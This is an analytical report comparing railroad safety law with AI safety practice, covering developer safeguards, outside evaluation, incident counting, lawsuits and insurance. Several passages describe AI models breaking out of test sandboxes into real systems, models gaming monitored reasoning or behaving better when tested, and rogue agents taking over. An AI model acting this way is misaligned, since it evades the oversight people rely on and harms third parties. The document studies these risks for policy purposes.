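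In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, eleven of them carrying hazardous materials, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Days later, crews released and burned the chemicals in five tank cars, and a black cloud spread over the town.

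Senators introduced the Railway Safety Act the following month, and a Senate committee approved it in May 2023. Trains' *Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act* (2026) notes that neither this version nor the second reached a full Senate vote. The 2026 version would require two-person crews on the largest railroads' freight trains and federal standards for the trackside detectors that measure the heat of passing bearings. It would also tighten inspections, retire older tank cars sooner, raise penalties, and apply stricter rules to more trains with hazardous cargo.

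The bill got furthest on May 21, 2026, when a House committee voted 54 to 11, over the railroads' opposition, to add it to a five-year transportation bill. President Trump backed the measure, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) links his support to his effort to win union votes in the midterm elections. The committee then approved the whole transportation bill 62 to 2.

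In July the administration asked senators to attach the Act either to that bill or to a temporary extension of existing programs. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the Senate committees involved, was leaning against putting it in an extension. The extension that Trump signed on September 2 runs only to December 11, according to Jeans-Gail (2026) in *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*.

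The Act was still not law by early December. The Democrats had won the midterms, and Senator Maria Cantwell, one of its main sponsors, was preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again. *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026) reported on November 21 that she called the Act "absolutely" a priority. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

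### The argument over the Act

Stout argues that railroads are already getting safer without the Act. Train accidents fell from 4.14 per million train-miles in 2005 to 2.55 in 2025, and seven railroad employees died on duty in 2023. Cantwell's side cites a 32 percent rise in accident rates between 2013 and 2023, reported in the Senate Commerce Committee's *During Week of East Palestine Derailment Anniversary, Cantwell Urges Commerce Chair*. Both can be true if most of the improvement came before 2013, and each side has picked the starting year that favors its argument.

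Stout also points out that the railroads acted without a mandate. He says that within months of the derailment, the largest companies had added about 1,000 detectors and lowered the temperature that triggers an alert. He attributes this to their fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. But the companies announced these steps in March 2023, the month senators introduced the bill, so they may also have been trying to prevent a law or prepare for one.

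The NTSB's findings suggest that the railroads' new limit of 170 degrees Fahrenheit above the air temperature would not have caught the failing bearing in time. At Salem, Ohio, the last detector before East Palestine, the bearing was 103 degrees above the air temperature. By the next detector, about twenty miles on, it was 253 degrees above, and it was too late. Stout argues that more manual inspections would have been useless because the bearing failed between detectors. He is probably right, but the same fact is a good argument for putting detectors closer together, or for comparing readings from one to the next, since the bearing had been only 38 degrees above at the detector before Salem. The industry has promised a shared standard for such comparisons.

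Stout's central objection is cost. The Act would order the FRA to write rules even if the agency's own analysis showed that they would cost more than they saved, as happened with positive train control. He assumes a cost of $10 billion over ten years and divides it by $2.6 million, the average property damage in a severe derailment. On those figures, the Act would have to prevent nearly 4,000 severe derailments to break even, which is impossible.

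Both numbers in that division are doubtful. The $10 billion is what positive train control cost, and Stout estimates the cost of only one part of the Act, detector spacing, at $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. The $2.6 million leaves out injuries, evacuations and contaminated land. Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle a single class action over East Palestine. Detector spacing might be worth its cost even if the whole Act is not. At $600 million per accident, it would pay for itself by preventing two to four accidents like East Palestine, while a $10 billion law would need to prevent about seventeen in a decade.

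Detectors are probably not worth their cost on small railroads. Stout cites a Minnesota study from March 2026 that found detectors would cost more than they saved on nearly 1,000 miles of smaller companies' track, whether they stood 10, 15 or 20 miles apart. The study is decent evidence for exempting such lines, but it is of little use for judging detectors on busy main lines.

Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2023 that higher costs could make people less safe by moving freight onto the roads. The Spokesman-Review's *Bipartisan, Cantwell-backed rail safety bill informed by Spokane officials advances* adds that trucks have far more accidents involving hazardous materials.

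The crew rule has the weakest evidence behind it. The FRA said in 2019 that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe, and Stout notes that it required two people in 2024 without any new statistics. Nearly all American freight trains already had at least two, so there was little data on one-person crews for comparison. The East Palestine train had a crew of three. The engineers' union, BLET, nevertheless lists the crew requirement among its priorities, along with rules for detectors and hazardous trains. IAM Union (2026), which represents machinists, blames cost-cutting, understaffing and longer trains for worsening safety. The unions have jobs at stake, as Stout observes, but the old brotherhoods were right about couplers even though they also had an interest in the 1893 Act.

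The NTSB and the unions' allies have the stronger argument on tank cars. The NTSB found that older cars at East Palestine broke open and fed the fire, and it called for removing such cars sooner. Stout replies that the fleet is changing anyway and will meet the existing deadline of May 2029. By his own figures, the share of cars meeting the new standard rose from 56 percent in 2021 to 59 percent in 2022. At three points a year, it would reach only about 78 percent by the deadline. His point about factory capacity is stronger, since a deadline that manufacturers cannot meet would probably be extended again.

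Instead of the Act, Stout would have the FRA set targets, such as a maximum number of derailments per million train-miles, and let each railroad decide how to meet them. The car builders' brake conditions of 1888 worked the same way, but anyone could check them in an afternoon with a test train. Derailment targets work reasonably well for common accidents, but a railroad could meet its target for years while running a serious risk of a rare accident like East Palestine, and the regulator would find out only after the accident.

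## Costly AI safety measures and how far developers have adopted them

By late 2026 the leading AI developers were testing their models before release and monitoring them in use, and some had begun to let outsiders examine their internal records. They did most of this voluntarily, though a few safety laws had taken effect. These are the main measures that cost a developer something:

| Measure | What the developer does | What it gives up |
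|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Looks for dangerous abilities and behavior in a new model | Staff time, computing power and some weeks or months of sales |
| Outside evaluation | Lets an independent group test models or inspect records | Staff time and some control over trade secrets |
| Protection of model weights | Guards the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run | Money, and easy access for its own researchers |
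| Monitoring in use | Screens what users ask and what models do, and blocks some of it | Computing power, speed, and customers whose harmless requests it blocks |
| Alignment research | Studies how to make models reliably do what people intend | Researchers and computing power that could go into stronger models |
| Waiting | Delays using a much stronger model to build the next one | Time, and perhaps its lead over rivals |

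### What the measures cost

Developers publish very few figures for what safety measures cost them. The best documented example is a delayed release. Anthropic first had its Mythos models, which are unusually good at breaking into computer systems, in February 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not sell them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," but he put no dollar value on it.

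Anthropic also blocks many questions about biology to stop people from making weapons. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the filters are, and that rivals sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against Anthropic. These were two of nine decisions he listed as commercially costly. He was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had an interest in stressing the sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a generally critical commentary, accepts that the nine decisions cost Anthropic a good deal but suspects other considerations forced several of them.

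OpenAI made the best-known commitment of resources to alignment research in July 2023. It pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

A safety measure that uses even a small share of a developer's computing power can be very expensive. Mowshowitz's list of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing. A measure that used 1 percent of that computing would cost $5 billion, half the lower estimate of what freight railroads spent on positive train control. No developer seems to have published what share of its computing goes to monitoring or testing.

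A developer loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. A developer four months ahead of its nearest rival would lose more than 60 percent of its lead if it waited 75 days alone. If every developer waited 75 days at the same stage, the lead would stay at four months and everybody's products would arrive 75 days later.

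A developer's monitoring works on its own models whatever its rivals do, so this problem differs from the one interchange caused for air brakes on mixed trains. But the first developer to adopt a safeguard may lose ground to its rivals, and the safeguard doesn't protect the public from their models. By October, Anthropic was reporting that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Holding Mythos back gave defenders a few months' head start, but if Anthropic alone had delayed much longer, the extra time would have helped less and less.

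### From promises to practice

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release and protect the model weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below those levels. Neither set of promises included a penalty for companies that broke them.

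Anthropic had made a similar promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger models to stronger safeguards. The third version of the policy dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A promise to stop alone is the most commercially damaging kind a developer can make, because rivals gain from it directly, so it is not surprising that Anthropic withdrew this one. But the promise would only have mattered when keeping it hurt Anthropic's business.

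Over the same period, outside review became more common. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's own models acting against human intentions as "very low, but not fully negligible." METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape their control.

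In September, Amodei then committed Anthropic to giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised within hours to "do the same." Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems from October 15, and could not veto what they published about risk.

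Reviewers have had some effect. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But readers still cannot check much of the reviewers' reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Outside evaluation does put trade secrets at risk, but that risk also gives a company a respectable reason to withhold whatever it likes. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

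On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed the premise of Amodei's proposal as a "sick conspiracy." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up: controls and monitoring for their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outsider to check them again, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the companies' terms as "police yourselves." The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

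Like the members of the Master Car Builders' Association, the accord's signatories are competitors who agreed to set common standards that nobody could enforce. But the car builders could easily use a test train to check whether a brake met their conditions. Under the accord, the outside auditor has to decide whether a company's controls are working, and the signatories have not agreed on how to measure that.

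Even a company that means to keep its promises can fail without noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemistry and biology. Anthropic had missed the gap earlier and now rated the risk higher. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes other lapses that Anthropic reported, including one instance in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also let training scores depend on the model's written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model scored on it may learn to write reasoning that merely looks harmless.

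Anthropic published these failures itself, which counts in its favor. Much less is public about similar failures at other companies, so Anthropic could look worse by comparison. Massachusetts had a similar problem with railroad accidents, because it kept unusually full records and could look more dangerous than states that didn't.

### Who counts the harm

The ICC's first count gave campaigners a national casualty figure for railroad workers. Nobody publishes a comparable yearly count for AI. Volunteers keep databases of AI incidents, drawn largely from news reports, but these are closer to the *Railroad Gazette*'s incomplete lists than to the ICC's count.

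Developers have counted some incidents themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it.

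Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

We cannot turn four incidents in 481 million transcripts into a rate of harm, because all four came from tests built by one partner, with the usual safeguards switched off. The search also left out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of a Claude model. The search was a serious effort, but it has the same weakness as the railroads' returns to the ICC, because the company responsible for the accidents also counted them. The fourth case came to light only because outsiders were about to see the records.

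Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments. After one such test, in which an OpenAI model was involved in an incident at the AI company Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. METR's president told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Congress had much the same need in 1888, when Coffin presented his estimates to the railroad commissioners.

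Better reporting could fix much of this for ordinary incidents, but it would do little for catastrophe, the harm that worries many AI researchers most. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports Amodei's warning that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, but there is no yearly toll to check such a warning against.

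The record so far settles little about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The ICC's first count, 1,972 deaths, was already fairly informative because a count that large would vary by chance by only about 4 percent. The count of AI catastrophes in the four years since ChatGPT appeared is zero. If the chance of one in any year is *p*, the chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)^4, which is still 5 percent when *p* is as high as 53 percent. It would take about three hundred years without a catastrophe to show with the same confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 percent, and that assumes the risk stays constant while the models keep changing. The record is therefore consistent both with the view that the danger is negligible and with the view that it is urgent.

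### Whether the measures work

By the end of 1887 railroad officials had watched Westinghouse's brake stop a fifty-car train without a damaging shock. No one has given a comparable demonstration of the measures meant to control a very capable model.

The closest thing to a trial of these measures is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were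 one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. A company that lets reviewers publish such a judgment is probably not hiding something much worse, though the reviewers could not have found what the report left out.

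The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they could not do much harm unnoticed. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, that protection shrinks with each stronger model. Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

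The air brake went through a similar stage, when it worked on short freight trains but not on long ones. The car builders could discover this by testing it on a fifty-car train, but an AI developer has to build a much stronger model before it can test whether its methods will work on that model. The model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment.

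Researchers inside and outside the companies agree that the methods are immature. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) thought current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at the tests.

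Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's best tests of whether a model could automate AI research no longer distinguish between strong models, because the models now do so well on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a later review with much fuller access, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence and could not agree on whether this had happened. A promise to act at a threshold is hard to enforce, or even to keep honestly, when nobody can say for certain where the threshold is.

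### Which measures pay for themselves

Developers have good commercial reasons to do some alignment research, because a model that follows instructions and does not delete a customer's files is a better product. They also have commercial reasons to test for faults before customers find them. Model weights are a developer's most valuable property, so developers would probably spend heavily on protecting them even without a law. They may still spend less than would be best for the public, because a stolen model could harm many people who are not their customers.

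Safeguards can also bring in revenue by making a release possible. Anthropic could sell Mythos widely once it had better protection against hacking. The biological filters bring in less revenue. They may prevent a terrible attack, and Anthropic has seen and blocked what may have been attempts to make weapons. But that benefit goes to the public, and biologists annoyed by the filters can take their business elsewhere.

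The drawbacks of monitoring depend on how a company does it. In its risk report, Anthropic distinguishes monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterward from barriers that stop an action before it happens. Reviewing actions afterward takes computing power but doesn't delay work. Barriers can prevent irreversible harm, but each false alarm interrupts someone.

Amodei argues that responsible practices also help a company attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and admire, but less likely to work for dull internal controls or ones that only slow research.

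Developers gain least from waiting, because it adds nothing to the product and a developer that waits alone may lose customers to competitors. Even so, Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. But a company that has just had an embarrassing accident has its own reasons to be careful, and those reasons may fade while the danger remains.

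Couplers and air brakes were expensive for early buyers but paid off for the industry once nearly every car had them. A rule requiring all AI developers to wait would be only partly similar. It would remove the penalty for waiting alone, but it would improve models only if developers used the time to work on them. In that respect it is closer to positive train control, which railroads installed because Congress required it.

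### The case against early requirements

Some people argue that it is too soon to require the methods because they are weak. Official requirements tend to last. If a law names a test, companies will train models to pass it and may stop looking for a better one, and officials may treat a pass as proof of safety. If a 2025 law had named the best tests of automated research available then, it would now require tests that no longer measure much.

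The railroads are a good example of this danger. The car builders' 1887 report favored electric valves. A law based on it would have put delicate electrical equipment on a million neglected freight cars, only months before Westinghouse made that equipment unnecessary.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes a proposal to turn safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. It also warns of "paper safety," in which a company produces a document that only confirms what it had already decided.

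They do not conclude that developers should be left alone. They object that AI safety cases start too late, with a finished model in which testers have found nothing alarming. Airplane builders have to show that they made careful decisions from the first design onward, not just that the airplane did not crash in tests. A regulator could require that kind of argument from AI developers without prescribing any particular test, but it would need staff who can recognize a bad argument.

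Cotra, who works at METR, thinks people are talking about auditing and verification before the science can support them, because companies' claims about risk are too vague to confirm or refute. She expects the industry will eventually need standards that apply to every company. For now she wants far more published evidence about each company's practices and how well they work, so that competitors can copy them and outside scientists can judge both the companies and their evaluators.

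The objection to premature rules therefore applies much more strongly to some requirements than to others. Requiring incident reports or published evidence does not commit anybody to a weak method. The ICC was counting casualties four years before Congress required couplers, and no inventor had to change a design as a result. A required wait does not depend on a proven method either, and it gives researchers time to look for one. But if the wait ends when a model is safe enough, rather than on a fixed date, somebody has to measure how safe the model is.

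## Lawsuits and insurance as pressure on AI developers

Once somebody has been harmed, a court decides whether the developer should pay, and it does not have to decide how safe a model is before its release. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggest that the prospect of expensive judgments could push frontier developers toward safer practices without action by Congress. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, though experts doubt that American law covers AI agents that act on their own.

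Lawsuits did little to make railroads buy couplers before 1893, because the companies' legal defenses limited what they paid for injuries. AI developers have fewer such defenses, and several have changed their chatbots after families sued. A disaster too large for any developer to pay for would be harder to prevent through lawsuits.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Under this test, if a $1 million safeguard would have removed a 1 percent chance of a $200 million loss, leaving it out was careless, because the expected loss was $2 million.

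Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. Claimants usually argue that the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate. In many states, they must describe a better design that the maker could reasonably have used. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill whose text is on congress.wiki, would apply a similar test to AI developers, except when a design is manifestly unreasonable. Under current law, a claimant may first have to persuade the judge that a model is a product, because the older cases mostly concern physical goods.

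Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. The claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's failure and that it was a foreseeable result. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which broke the chain of causation, although they made exceptions. Families suing over chatbots at least have the conversations as evidence.

A company attacked by an AI agent may have much less evidence to support a claim. The owner of a system that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests could blame Anthropic or the partner that built the tests, but would need evidence from inside both companies to show which precaution would have stopped the model. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are often the only losses a hacked company suffers.

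Negligence law also leaves victims to bear the loss when a developer took every reasonable precaution. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. A contributor to a debate in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that contracts don't solve this because a bystander has never agreed to any terms with the developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the gaps in liability for agents are especially important for the developers of the underlying models.

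### The chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused Setzer's death.

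In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing to release the model sooner. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had broken its terms of use. Railroads similarly cited the rule against coupling moving cars. In either case, a claimant can reply that the company knew people ignored the rule.

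Both companies changed their products soon after being sued:

| Date | Change | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI added referrals to a suicide hotline and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia sued |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers | Two Texas families sued |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls | The Raines sued in August, and federal regulators opened an inquiry into chatbots |
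| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 | More families sued, and senators proposed banning companion chatbots for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI began estimating users' ages so that it could apply teenage safeguards | Seven more lawsuits followed *Raine* in November |

Character.AI made its first changes almost as soon as Garcia sued, so the lawsuit probably prompted or at least hastened them. The ban on open-ended chats for minors followed pressure from regulators and legislators as well as lawsuits, so lawsuits deserve only part of the credit. The ban also cost the company some business, though minors made up only about a tenth of its users.

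Many more plaintiffs have since sued. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Plaintiffs have also begun to sue over harms other than suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

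These are still allegations, and even several settlements would not establish what the law requires. But settlements attach a financial cost to a type of harm, and developers can reduce that cost by finding and fixing the fault themselves. Employers responded to higher accident costs in much the same way after 1908.

Developers may also have trouble arguing that users accepted the risk. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that people could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument, which is close to the old defense that a brakeman knew the coupler was dangerous.

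### Common practice and reasonable care

If most AI developers skip a precaution, one of them can argue that skipping it was reasonable. Judge Learned Hand considered this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank one of each tug's barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other captains in the area had heard the weather warnings by radio and taken shelter.

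Few tug companies supplied their crews with radios, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He agreed that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it would have kept the tugs in port.

This rule would have helped a brakeman whose employer argued that every other railroad used links and pins, although a coupler, unlike a radio, also needed a compatible one on the next car. Most AI safeguards are like the radio because they work even if other developers don't adopt them, so a developer could not easily defend its failure to monitor its agents by saying that no other developer did so.

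Some advocates of liability argue that voluntary AI standards already matter in negligence cases, because a developer that ignores published guidance on testing, or breaks its own safety policy, gives a claimant evidence that it was careless. This is generally right. American courts often let juries hear about industry standards, and many let them hear about a company's internal rules, although neither is conclusive proof of what care was reasonable.

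It is unclear how much weight AI standards would carry. *Garcia* settled without a verdict on the care a developer owes, and the chatbot cases mostly concern conversations with vulnerable users rather than the loss of control or mass attacks that frontier safety policies address. Those policies are also vague enough that two experts could honestly disagree about whether a developer had tested a model "adequately."

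A company can also rewrite its own standard, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to slow down or stop even if other developers did not. If courts treated such promises as the measure of reasonable care, lawyers would have good reason to advise companies against making them. The car builders' choice of a standard coupler gave brakemen a safer design to point to in court, but few railroads bought it while they still had other legal defenses. Voluntary standards probably add to the legal risk of a developer that falls far behind the others, but there is little evidence that they yet force developers to do much more than they already do.

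### When the damage exceeds the company

Even a perfect court could collect only what a developer has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. The developer can pay at most $500 billion, so its expected payment is $0.5 billion a year, or five cents for every dollar of expected harm.

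Now suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. It would save the world an expected $5 billion a year but the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer that considered only its own money would not buy it. Larger damages would make no difference, since the company would already be bankrupt.

Liability may add less than $0.5 billion a year, because a developer that caused such a disaster would probably lose most of its value even if nobody sued. The people who run it also have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own safety, but those reasons exist without liability and so are not among its benefits.

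A railroad, by contrast, could afford to pay much more for a dead brakeman than the law made it pay, and better law could correct that. For an AI catastrophe, the law has to hold the developer liable beforehand, while it can still pay. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for changes that would make companies liable for catastrophic risk as well as for what their systems do.

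### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill that would apply this rule to catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. According to the institute's summary, a developer that released its model weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions made by others. The bill would also bar forced arbitration and void contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers, much as Congress voided the railroads' releases in 1908.

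A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute relies on product liability instead. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer and direct courts to consider testing, security and the means of human control when deciding whether a model was defective. This is a smaller change, and victims would still have to prove a defect, which may be their hardest task when the system is poorly understood.

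The main advantage of strict liability is that it would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no judge or regulator has thought of. The most common objection is that it would discourage innovation. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But a developer collects only part of the value that its customers and the public get from a model, so if it had to pay for all of the harm, it might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. The objection is stronger for ordinary uses than for catastrophes, where few people would want a developer to leave others to pay for the damage. However, strict liability alone would not change the calculation for the $500 billion company.

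### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main answer to that problem, in a 2024 article, is to charge developers extra for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that they pay for the risk while they still have money. The LawAI commentary likewise recommends consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely.

The damages needed for each near miss depend on how many near misses occur per catastrophe. In the invented example, liability leaves $9.5 billion of the yearly expected harm uncovered. With a thousand near misses per catastrophe, the developer would have about one a year, and an extra $9.5 billion for each would cover the gap. With only twenty per catastrophe, each would have to cost $475 billion, almost the company's entire value. Near-miss damages therefore work well only for dangers that give frequent warning.

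American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed single-digit multiples of the actual damages, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, nine times that would be $900 million, less than a tenth of the $9.5 billion. Courts have sometimes considered potential harm, but a claimant would still have to persuade them to count a catastrophe that mostly threatened people outside the case.

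A jury would also have to estimate how close a near miss came to disaster. METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether a model had crossed a warning threshold, and a jury would have less time and knowledge than they did. Heavy damages might also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its four break-ins by checking its own records, and a company facing billions in damages for each discovery might check less thoroughly. A law could offset this by requiring reports and making concealment more expensive than disclosure.

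### Insurance

A government could require developers to buy liability insurance before releasing a powerful model. A good insurer would inspect the developer and charge more for careless practices, so the developer would pay for risk every year instead of only after an accident. The insurance could also compensate victims if the developer went bankrupt and couldn't pay them.

Insurers have so far been reluctant to take on much of this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission for their own exclusions, although AIG had no immediate plans to use them. These exclusions mostly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, whose existing policies might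 no longer cover that use.

Some insurers sell separate AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and since 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered policies for losses that businesses suffer when AI tools such as chatbots make mistakes. Frontier developers have found it much harder to get enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. A $300 million policy would cover 0.003 percent of a $10 trillion loss.

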